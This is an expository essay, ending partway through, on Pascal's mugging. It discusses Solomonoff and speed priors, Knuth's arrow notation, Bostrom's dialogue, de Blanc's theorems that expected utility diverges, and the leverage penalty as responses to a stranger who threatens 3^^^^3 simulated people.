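# Description length as a prior for vast simulated populations and threats against them

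## What description length is, and the threat against 3^^^^3 simulated people

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger makes a claim that is almost certainly false, but the stake, though finite, is so large that standard expected-value reasoning still favors acting on the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007).

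In his example, a stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix, in the 1999 film of that name, is a simulated world whose inhabitants think it is real, so the stranger is claiming that our world runs on a computer and that he has access to whatever lies outside it. The number 3^^^^3 is a whole number far too large to write out in digits, even with every atom in the known universe as paper.

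Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. But two widely used theories, one about how to choose and one about how to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence, together seem to imply that he should pay, and it is not obvious which theory is wrong.

### Expected utility

The theory of choice is expected-utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

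EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The theory recommends the action with the highest total. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give an example in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. If money measures utility, it is rational to choose a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $10, because half of $100 is $50.

Paying the stranger costs five dollars. Refusing adds 3^^^^3 × p expected deaths, where p is the amount by which refusing raises the probability of the killings. If a life is worth a million times as much as five dollars, you should pay whenever p is greater than 1/(1,000,000 × 3^^^^3). The decision therefore depends on how small p is, and on whether anything besides a wish to keep the money could justify making it that small.

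### Description length

Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, so they need a starting probability, or prior, for each hypothesis. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the establishment view as one on which rationality requires only that priors be coherent. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed something more ambitious, a universal prior that bases the probability of a hypothesis on the length of its shortest description. Its advocates present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

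Length only makes sense relative to a language, and Solomonoff's language is that of a computer. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer, with a finite list of instructions and unlimited memory. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any program, including programs that imitate every other machine. Fix one universal machine and call it U. The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

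K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here l(p) is the length of the program p. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though that constant can be arbitrarily large.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) illustrates the definition with a string of ten thousand 1s. A program can print it with a loop, and the only part of the program that depends on the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. The first ten thousand bits of π have a similarly short description, because a program of fixed size generates them. A record of ten thousand coin tosses is very unlikely to have a description much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

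No program can compute K for every object. If one could, a small search program could use it to find and print the first number whose description length is at least m. The search program would need only about 2 log m bits to specify m, plus a constant, so for large m it would describe that number in fewer than m bits, which is a contradiction. But anyone can bound K(x) from above by exhibiting a program that prints x, because K(x) is at most that program's length. The argument for paying the stranger needs only an upper bound, because an upper bound on a hypothesis's description length gives a lower bound on its prior.

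### The universal prior, and the cost of twenty bits

The universal prior gives x a weight of about 2^-K(x). Each extra bit of description halves the weight, and this halving is the complexity penalty.

The weights can work as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 2^n programs of length n would contribute 2^n × 2^-n = 1 to the total, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Leonid Levin and others therefore worked with machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another. The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) gives the general result that the sum of 2^-K(x) over all x is at most 1.

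If a fair coin toss supplies each bit of U's input, the chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of l bits is 2^-l. No program is the beginning of another, so a run of tosses can spell out at most one program, and the chances of all the programs therefore add up to at most 1. The exact definition of the prior is the probability that U prints x when its input is random. This probability includes every program for x, however long. The shortest one contributes 2^-K(x), and Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* presents a theorem of Levin's showing that all the others together raise the total by no more than a constant factor.

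Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calculates how much evidence it takes to overcome the penalty. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a prior of 2^-20, or one in 1,048,576. Evidence multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 therefore brings the hypothesis to about even odds.

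People collect that much evidence all the time. Before you toss a coin 20 times, the probability of any exact sequence is one in 1,048,576. Once you have tossed it and written down the sequence, you are right to believe it, because what you saw is more than a million times more probable if the coin fell that way than if it did not.

This is why proponents of the universal prior worry little about small starting weights. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound for a predictor that averages over all hypotheses by their priors. If the true hypothesis has prior w and predicts every observation with certainty, the total probability that the predictor assigns to wrong observations over all time is at most ln(1/w). For a 20-bit hypothesis, the bound is just under 14. They give a similar guarantee for decisions, but it assumes a limit on the loss from any single decision, and there is no such limit when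 a stranger can name any number of victims.

### How a short program can name 3^^^^3

The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, an article in the journal *Science*, used upward arrows, which people now often type as carets. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
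- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^^3 = 3^^^(3^^^3)

The double arrow builds towers of exponents, so 3^^4 is a tower of four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)), which has about 3.6 trillion digits. For comparison, Knuth's estimate of the average number of attempts a monkey would need to type *Hamlet* at random has about 40,000 digits. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. Getting from there to 3^^^^3 takes roughly 3^^^3 rounds of building towers. The first tower has 3^^^3 threes, and each later tower has as many threes as the value of the one before it.

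The program for all this is tiny. Let up(k, n) stand for a 3, then k arrows, then n. Three rules are enough to compute it:

- if k is 1, the answer is 3^n
- if n is 1, the answer is 3
- otherwise, the answer is up(k − 1, up(k, n − 1))

up(3, 3) gives 3^^^3 and up(4, 3) gives 3^^^^3, though the two expressions differ by only one character. No physical computer could finish either calculation, but description length measures only the program's length, not the time or memory it would use. Yudkowsky opened the 2007 post with this observation.

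Most numbers this large have no short program. Hutter's guide puts the description length of a whole number n at no more than about log n + 2 log log n bits (with logarithms to base 2), and for most numbers it is at least log n. Some numbers have much shorter programs. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that if n is 2^m, a program can specify m and then double repeatedly, which takes only about log m bits. The stranger gets to choose his number, and the one he chooses, 3^^^^3, has a very short program.

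### A googol lives and a googolplex lives

*Pascal's Muggle* compares the stake and the penalty using numbers that are easier to handle. In it, a stranger offers to save lives for five dollars, whereas the stranger in the earlier version threatened to end them, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. If his story takes 333 bits to describe, its prior is about 2^-333, or 5.7 × 10^-101, and the expected number of lives saved is a little over one half. That is still worth more than five dollars, but every ten additional bits divide the expected number by about a thousand. At 400 bits it is about 4 × 10^-21, which makes the offer worth far less than five dollars.

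The story very likely needs that many bits. "Magic powers from outside the Matrix" is a short phrase in English, but a program for it would have to specify the laws of the outer universe, a connection between that universe and ours, and the mind of a being who makes such offers. Yudkowsky compares the god Thor with Maxwell's equations as an explanation of lightning. Thor is easier to describe in words, but a program that simulates his mind would be much longer than one that simulates the equations. The complexity penalty is therefore large enough to offset stakes of a googol lives.

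If the stranger offers a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the story would have to take about 3.3 googol bits to describe to offset that number. The observable universe holds around 10^80 atoms, so that is more than a hundred billion billion bits per atom. But the story's description is hardly longer than before, because the stranger's powers and motives are unchanged and the program for the number contains just one more exponentiation.

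| Lives at stake | Description length that would offset the stake |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | about 60 bits |
| 10^80 | about 266 bits |
| a googol (10^100) | about 333 bits |
| a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits |
| 3^^^3 | about 1.6 times a tower of threes one layer shorter |

The penalty is a single exponential, 2^-K. It can outweigh a stake built by one exponentiation, because the exponent is of ordinary size and a realistic hypothesis can easily have that many bits. A stake built by two or more exponentiations outweighs the penalty, and the same growth keeps the sum of expected utilities over all hypotheses from converging. When the stranger threatens 3^^^^3 people, exactly how improbable he is hardly matters. In 2007, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are characters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction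 still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

He was thinking of an artificial reasoner. A person would laugh at the stranger and walk on, but a program that used a bounded form of Solomonoff's method would act on the result of its calculation unless its designers had built in a similar reflex.

### Pascal's wager and Bostrom's dialogue

The name refers to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. He argued that one should live as if God exists, because a believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists and loses only some finite pleasures if not. The argument depends on the reward being infinite, since any positive probability, however small, multiplied by infinity is infinity. A well-known reply is that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Each of them also offers an infinite reward,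 so the rewards arguably cancel.

This reply does not carry over directly to a finite stake, because two finite numbers cancel only if they are equal. It may well be possible that paying the stranger would cause the deaths he says it would prevent. But this would settle the matter only if the probability that paying causes the deaths matched the probability that it prevents them to within about one part in 3^^^^3. If the two differ by more than that, the difference multiplied by the stake decides the choice.

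Nick Bostrom brought the problem into academic philosophy with a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, and Pascal sensibly answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100. The mugger then offers utility instead of money, claiming magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of it. At the mugger's prompting, Pascal agrees that his own utility is unbounded and proportional to the number of happy days he lives.

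Pascal gives a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^15) that the mugger has the powers. He gives one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

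Baumann (2009), replying in the same issue of *Analysis*, objected that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. This is a fair criticism of the dialogue, since Pascal had just refused to treat a promise of money as equally credible at every size, but he drops that caution when the mugger offers happy days instead. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan against future muggings.

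In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objected that the mugger's offer of a thousand quadrillion (10^18) days is too small to create the problem he had in mind. About 60 bits of description are enough to offset a stake of that size. He would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random person's having such powers, so the offer fails on ordinary complexity grounds. He also objected to people calling any high-stakes charitable cause a Pascal's Mugging, since numbers up to about 10^80 don't create the problem either.

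The complaint seems right about the universal prior, but it weakens Bostrom's own point less. Bostrom's Pascal assigns the same credence to every promise the mugger might make, rather than deriving it from description length, and a large enough promise outweighs any fixed credence. The threat against 3^^^^3 people is harder to escape because the probability can fall as the threat grows, under a general rule that many people find attractive, but it still falls too slowly to offset the number of people.

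Anyone who wants to keep the five dollars has to change something in the calculation. They could use a prior that falls with the computing time or memory a hypothesis needs, or with the number of beings whose fate it puts in one person's hands. They could divide a world's probability among its observers, so that each member of a vast population counts for very little. They could cap utilities, so that 3^^^^3 deaths would not be 3^^^^3 times as bad as one, or ignore probabilities below some threshold. They could also treat the threat as a message from someone who gains five dollars if he is believed, whether or not his claim about the simulated people is true. Someone who accepts the calculation as it stands would pay the five dollars.

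## The case that length-based priors leave vast populations too probable to ignore

So far the calculation has covered only the stranger's hypothesis, with one number of victims. The universal prior gives weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, including many with populations even larger than 3^^^^3. When the calculation covers these too, the stakes can outgrow the penalty without limit, and the expected utility of an action may be undefined.

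### Numbers with short programs

For every whole number N, K(N) is at most about log N + 2 log log N, with logarithms to base 2, so 2^-K(N) is never much less than 1/(N × (log N)²). If a hypothesis involves N victims, multiplying this weight by N gives an expected number of victims of at least about 1/(log N)², ignoring the bits needed to describe the rest of the hypothesis. For a patternless number near a googol, that is about one in 110,000. Squaring N only divides this bound by four, so for typical numbers the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the number of victims.

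When a huge number has a short program, the length penalty is far too small to offset its size. A program for the tower 3^^k needs only a fixed rule for building towers and the number k, so K(3^^k) is at most about log k + 2 log log k plus a constant. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, including the rule, and k takes five more. The prior is then about 3 × 10^-303. At k = 3 there are 7.6 trillion victims, so the expected number is about 2 × 10^-290, which is negligible. At k = 4 the number of victims has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying by the prior removes only about 303 of them. At k = 5 the digit count itself has about 3.6 trillion digits, while the prior is almost unchanged.

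Whatever limit M you choose, some k makes 3^^k × 2^-K(3^^k) greater than M.

### The objection that probabilities must add up to 1

The probabilities of all the possible numbers of victims cannot add up to more than 1, but this alone does not force the probability of 3^^^3 victims below one in 3^^^3. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong, reaches a bound of this kind by adding an assumption. Let f(N) be the probability that giving a stranger $1,000 saves exactly N beings. The post treats it as reasonable that f falls steadily as N grows. Then f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(N) are all at least f(N), so N × f(N) cannot exceed 1, and f(N) is at most 1/N.

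This is correct if f falls steadily. The universal prior does not fall steadily, because it gives 3^^^3 far more weight than a patternless number of a thousand digits. The author grants this and treats it as a reason not to use description length as a prior for N.

A commenter defended the preference for round numbers by asking whether a big business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or for $945,234,567. The author answered that the round price represents a range of nearby values, and that the number of beings tortured in a universe is unlikely to be round. That answer seems right for a population whose size nobody chose, but wrong for a number that somebody picks. The commenter pointed out that if the stranger can kill any number of people, he can kill 3^^^^3 of them as easily as he can say so.

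If probabilities don't have to fall steadily as N grows, requiring them to add up to 1 is a much weaker constraint. The probability of N cannot be 1/N or more for every N past some point, because 1/N + 1/(N+1) + 1/(N+2) + ... is infinite. But it can be more than 1/N for infinitely many widely spaced values of N. For example, a toy prior could give probability 2^-k to a population of 2^(2^k), for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and zero to every other size. The nonzero probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which add up to exactly 1, and each is more than 1/N for its population size N.

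| k | Population, 2^(2^k) | Probability | Expected people from this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 1/8 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1/16 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 1/32 | 134,217,728 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 1/64 | about 2.9 × 10^17 |

The term for k = 5 is already 2^27, or about 134 million expected people, and later terms grow without limit. The universal prior behaves the same way, except that its widely spaced numbers include power towers such as 3^^k, which grow much faster.

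Even a prior that falls steadily may not fall fast enough. Let f(N) be proportional to 1/(N × (log N)²), starting from N = 2. This prior can be scaled to add up to 1, but it gives about a one in 500 chance of at least a googol victims, and the expected number of victims is infinite. The post's author thought that any reasonable f would also handle a threat against "more than" 3^^^3 beings. That requires f to fall faster than about 1/N², and a prior can add up to 1 without falling that fast.

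Another LessWrong post, *A very tentative refutation of Pascal's mugging*, argued that each additional victim makes the threat less probable, just as 3^^^^3 coins are far less likely than two to all land heads. But the coin comparison holds only if you are certain that the coins are fair, as a commenter's reply shows. Suppose you give one chance in a billion to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads. Past about 40 tosses, the probability of an unbroken run of heads stays near one in a billion, however long the run. Someone with the power to kill any number of people is like that coin, because his power takes no more explaining when he uses it on more people.

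A prior that falls fast enough, such as one proportional to 1/N³, keeps the expected number finite. But it penalizes size itself, which requires a justification other than description length.

### From one large term to a sum with no value

*Pascal's Muggle* explains why the universal prior can work well for prediction and badly for decisions. A hypothesis gives an observation a probability between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with weight w can move the overall prediction by at most w. Long programs have tiny weights, so the sum settles quickly. Utilities have no such limits. In Yudkowsky's illustration, hypotheses with probabilities around 2^-100 in which our slightest action affects 3^^4 people would dominate our decisions if even less probable hypotheses about 3^^5 people did not outweigh them. If the contributions to expected utility never start to shrink, their sum diverges, meaning it never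 settles on a finite value.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that it happens in a simple model. An agent gives an unknown environment a whole number as input and receives a whole number as output. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and knows the results. It now wants the expected utility of an input k that it has not tried. Each hypothesis h is a function from inputs to outputs, so the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the utility of the output it predicts, and adds up the results:

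EU(k) = Σ p(h) × U(h(k))

De Blanc makes two assumptions:

- Every computable function that fits the known results has a positive probability, with a computable lower bound. If we number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, there is a computable rule that takes the number of a program for such a function and returns a positive floor under the function's probability.
- Utility, ignoring its sign, is everywhere at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

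The prior need not be computable, which matters because no program can compute the universal prior exactly. The universal prior does have a computable lower bound. Specifying program number n takes at most about log n + 2 log log n bits, plus a constant, so the program's weight is at least 2 to the power of minus that length.

The proof depends on a function B that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. B(x) is the largest output that any of programs 0 to x gives for input k, leaving out programs that run forever. De Blanc compares B with the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which measure the most a Turing machine of a given size can write before it halts. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere.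 A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can use its own number, so some program, numbered s, outputs F(s) whatever its input. But B(s) is at least as large as the output of program s, which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

De Blanc then turns each program n into a hypothesis, G(n), which works as follows:

1. If the agent has already tried the input, output the known result.
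2. Otherwise, run program n on k and call the result m.
3. Search for the first whole number whose utility is certain to be at least m in size, and output that number.

The first step makes G(n) fit all the past data. The search in the third step always succeeds because an unbounded computable function bounds utility from below. So whenever program n halts on k, the agent must give G(n) a positive probability.

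For each j, the program that produces B(j) can be converted into a hypothesis in this way, with at least B(j) in utility at stake. The hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound, so its reciprocal is at most some computable function q(j). Since B overtakes every computable function infinitely often, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For those j, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. An infinite sum converges only if its terms approach zero, so the expected utility does not converge.

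More evidence would not help, because G(n) can reproduce any finite record before departing from it. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Subtracting one action's expected utility from another's, hypothesis by hypothesis, does not remove the divergence. The terms for G(n) cancel, because G(n) gives the same output for every untried input. But a slightly longer version of G(n) could output the high-stakes number only for k, and 0 for every other untried input. These versions leave infinitely many terms of size 1 or more in the difference.

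The assumption most open to question is probably that the prior has a computable floor. A floor that depends only on the program's number doesn't reflect how much is at stake, which no program can compute in general because it would first have to determine which programs halt. A prior that shrinks in proportion to running time, or to the number of people affected, has no computable floor of this kind, so the theorem doesn't rule out penalties on running time or population size.

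### Repeated interaction, and four ways out

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that make many decisions and learn something after each one, as most agents do. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and then receives a perception, which can depend on all its actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing each action from the history, and utility is a function of the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, chooses its actions by comparing the expected utilities of policies.

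No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so de Blanc needs a new definition of "unbounded". Utility is computably unbounded from above if a program can read finite beginnings of sequences and compute a minimum utility that holds for every continuation, with no limit on how high that minimum can be. The proof is then much the same as before. The troublesome hypotheses are environments that match the history so far and then produce a fixed sequence of perceptions with enormous utility.

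The expected utility of every policy is either positive infinity or undefined if utility is computably unbounded from above, and either negative infinity or undefined if utility is computably unbounded from below. If both hold, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

De Blanc lists four possible responses. One is to use a smaller set of hypotheses that leaves out some computable environments. This gives zero probability to environments that no evidence has refuted, though few people would object to excluding one that follows ordinary physics until next Tuesday and then follows a script. It is also hard to write a general rule that excludes such scripted environments and keeps every hypothesis that might be true.

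Another response is to use a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is the description length of the perception sequence, which is unbounded but, he writes, has a finite expected value. The expected value is finite under the prior he uses as an illustration, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^-i, but not under the universal prior. There, the sequences with a description length of m bits have a combined weight of at least about 2^-K(m), and m × 2^-K(m) has no upper limit, for the same reason that N × 2^-K(N) has none.

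He suggests that the simplest response may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence. The remaining option, letting utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, is directly relevant to the stranger's threat.

### People whom nobody will ever see

The stranger's victims would be in a simulation that you never see, so your perceptions might be exactly the same whether they live or die. The 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends on perceptions, so it does not cover someone who cares about the victims themselves. Neither does the 2007 theorem, in which utility depends on the environment's output. De Blanc called the 2009 paper's assumption perhaps its most philosophically questionable, and compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. LessWrong's reference article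 on *Pascal's Mugging* warns that people sometimes misread his work as showing that any agent with an unbounded utility function over outcomes is inconsistent, which the article says has not yet been demonstrated.

Applying the argument to unseen people requires a further assumption about what the prior covers. The universal prior assigns probabilities to the strings that a machine prints, and in prediction those strings are observations. Two programs that print the same observations add to the probability of the same string, even if one of them also computes a universe full of people and prints nothing about it. The definition therefore does not determine how probable those people are. To give them a probability, we have to assume that each program describes a whole world and that the program's weight is the probability that its world is the real one. Utility then has to be a function of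 the world, and a program must be able to compute a lower limit on how much is at stake in it.

On that assumption, adding people to a world takes few extra bits. A commenter on *A very tentative refutation of Pascal's mugging* suggested taking any program for a possible world and adding a separate universe in which 3^^^^3 people die. If the addition takes k bits, the new program has 2^-k times the weight of the old one, and k is tiny compared with 3^^^^3. The number of people can also be the output of an arbitrary program n. These enlarged worlds can then replace G(n) in de Blanc's proof, because they fit all the data, their weights have a computable lower bound, and their populations grow as fast as B does. Expected utility therefore diverges even for someone who cares about people they will never see.

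The post's author objected that one could just as well add a universe in which 3^^^^3 lives are saved, and that nothing in a separate universe depends on whether you hand over five dollars. The commenter replied that the program could include such a dependence with some more bits. The reply seems right. People who die whatever you do have no bearing on your choice, but a program that checks whether you paid is not astronomically longer than one that doesn't.

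Someone could still reject the assumption and use the universal prior only to predict observations. The prior would then assign no probability to the stranger's victims, so this argument for paying would fail. But the prior would also assign no probability to anything else the person will never observe, including what happens to their children after the person dies, and most people want a decision theory to cover that.

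### One hypothesis in charge, or no verdict at all

A very improbable hypothesis can determine a choice even when every expected utility is finite. A reasoner that considers only programs of up to 10,000 bits has a finite number of hypotheses, so if each involves a finite stake, all its expected utilities are finite. But some of those programs produce populations so large that the hypotheses about them determine almost every decision, unless their contributions to expected utility almost exactly cancel.

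An expected value can also diverge without any dominant hypothesis. In the St. Petersburg game, which dates back to Nicolas Bernoulli in 1713, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite even though no single length contributes much.

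When the sums diverge, expected-utility theory makes no recommendation about whether to pay the stranger, because the expected utilities of paying and refusing are both infinite or both undefined. A commenter on *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* pointed out that reordering the terms of such a sum can make it rise or fall without limit, and called this an "even bigger problem" than the mugging.

Yudkowsky took a similar view in *Pascal's Muggle*. He described the failure to converge as worse than paying the mugger, and regretted not making clear in 2007 that the problem came from this failure. He also called de Blanc's paper "similar-but-different".

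LessWrong users have disagreed about whether Pascal's mugging and the divergence of expected utility are the same problem. Some argue that anyone who takes tiny probabilities of vast stakes seriously must consider more than the mugger's offer, including the chance of persuading him to offer more and the chance that another mugger around the corner will offer 4^^^4 units of utility for the same five dollars. On this view, the endless list of possibilities is essentially de Blanc's series. Others think divergence is an important problem but not the one the mugging raises.

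*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues that the mugger himself matters little. By Bayes' rule, his request can multiply the probability of the claim by at most one over the probability of receiving such a request. That factor might be less than 100 at a philosophy event, and would be at most a few billion if only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick. Either factor is trivial next to 3^^^3. So if your prior is high enough to make you pay, you should probably have been giving money to strangers who never threatened anyone.

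Both problems arise because stakes can grow faster than the penalty on length, but they are still worth separating because a remedy for one may leave the other in place. The limit of 10,000 bits prevents divergence but not domination. Bounding utility also prevents divergence, but a remote hypothesis can still dominate if the bound is high enough. The artificial reasoner that worried Yudkowsky in *Pascal's Mugging* might well have had finite sums, in which case its problem would have been domination.

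## The case for lowering the prior as computing cost or influence grows

Description length doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Three short rules define 3^^^^3, but a computer that simulated 3^^^^3 people would presumably need at least one step for each of them. One way to lower the probability of the stranger's threat is therefore to assign a low probability to long computations. Another is to leave the probability of vast populations unchanged but assign a low probability to any one person controlling their fate.

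### The speed prior

In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which takes running time into account. Filan, Hutter and Leike restate his definition and add a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016).

Schmidhuber's prior comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, the machine runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^(i − l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 10-bit program gets one step and a 3-bit program gets 128. If a program prints x within its steps for phase i, that phase adds 2^-i × 2^-l to the weight of x. Filan and colleagues show that the total over all phases is, to within a constant factor,

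Σ 2^-2l(p) / t(p)

where the sum covers every program p that prints x, and t(p) is the number of steps p takes to print it. Their own variant counts the length only once:

Σ 2^-l(p) / t(p)

In the variant, doubling the running time halves the weight, so it costs as much as one extra bit of description.

Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 100 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, and the other is 120 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps. The universal prior gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight. The variant adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length, which makes the totals 140 and 130, so it gives the longer program 1,024 times as much weight. Schmidhuber's original counts every bit of length twice, which makes the totals 240 and 250, so it still favors the shorter program by 1,024 to 1.

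Under the variant, strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. Every program that prints one of these strings takes more than t steps, so the program's weight is less than (2^-l)/t. The 2^-l terms add up to at most 1, so the weights add up to at most 1/t.

Much the same reasoning limits the stranger's threat. Let each program describe a whole world, and let t(p) be its total running time. If a world with N(p) victims takes at least N(p) steps to simulate, the expected number of victims over all programs is

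Σ N(p) × 2^-l(p) / t(p) ≤ Σ 2^-l(p) ≤ 1

The sum converges, whatever numbers the programs name.

Here t(p) is the program's total running time. In Filan and colleagues' definition, the count instead stops once the program has printed the string, so a program could print everything you have seen so far and then simulate 3^^^^3 people without the simulation lowering its weight. Counting the whole run prevents this, but it also gives zero weight to any world that never ends.

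The limit of one victim also holds only before any evidence is considered. Someone who has observed the world already believes it is ordinary, and the program for an ordinary world also takes some time, T, to run. If the stranger's story adds 1,000 bits to that program and N steps to its running time, the world with the threat is 2^-1000 × T/(T + N) times as probable as the ordinary world alone. Multiplying by N gives an expected number of victims below 2^-1000 × T, however large N is. If T is 10^120, that is about 10^-181, which is too small to justify paying the stranger five dollars. If T is much larger than 2^1000, the limit is too high to be useful.

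### Whether costly worlds are less likely to be real

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a penalty on computing time and memory and wrote, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He asked whether he should then conclude that the universe is probably a coarse simulation of his own mind, since that would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics. He also asked whether he should expect the galaxies to be tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would need less memory.

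The strength of this argument depends on how much computation real physics takes. The variant of the speed prior adds a one-bit penalty for each doubling of the running time, so a universe that takes 10^120 steps is penalized by only about 400 bits. A coarse simulation of one mind would avoid most of that penalty, but its program would have to specify the mind and its memories, which a program for physics can generate from simple laws. The extra description would probably take far more than 400 bits. Replacing a hundred billion galaxies with a simulated backdrop might cut the running time by a factor of a hundred billion, but that would reduce the penalty by only about 37 bits, and no 37-bit program could generate a backdrop that matches what telescopes record.

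However, the known general methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For 10^80 atoms, the penalty could be around 10^80 bits. The prior would then strongly favor the coarse simulation, as Yudkowsky feared.

With T near 2^(10^80), the defense against the stranger also fails. The limit of 2^-1000 × T expected victims is astronomically large, so anyone who believed in real quantum physics would still have to pay. The speed prior would protect them only if it led them to conclude that the physics is fake.

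The speed prior has merits as a method of prediction. Unlike the universal prior, it is computable, although Filan and colleagues show that their variant may need doubly exponential time. They also prove that it learns well in worlds that take little computation. If some program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length, then the number of mistakes in the first n predictions grows no faster than log n. This guarantee does not cover a world that takes exponential time to compute.

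A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected more generally that a utility function exists to reflect our preferences, so we may adjust it if it leads to the wrong actions, but probabilities should match the world as closely as possible. On this view, the trouble that long computations cause for decisions is not evidence that such computations are rare. That seems right, so a penalty needs some support besides its convenience.

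### Few people can control the fate of many

The American economist Robin Hanson suggested such support in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. He proposed assuming a low correlation between states of the world that hurt many people and what a random person claims to be able to bring about. He thought this might be more promising than making such states improbable in themselves, as other commenters had proposed. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson had identified the underlying problem. If 3^^^^3 people exist, he replied, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, so the probability that any one of them has it should fall in proportion to their number.

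*Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and makes it more exact, with some slack in what counts as control. Someone is solely responsible for an event if the causal chain runs through no more than 10 people's decisions, and a decision settles someone's fate if no more than about 10 decisions matter that much to how the person's life turns out. The paper concludes that an agent picked at random from all those in reality has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people.

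The figure comes from counting pairs of a controller and a person they control. At most 10 decisions settle each person's fate, and at most 10 people share responsibility for each decision, so each person has at most 100 controllers. If M people exist, there are at most 100 × M pairs. Anyone who controls X people accounts for X of those pairs, so there can be at most 100 × M/X such controllers. The chance of picking one at random from the M people is therefore at most 100/X.

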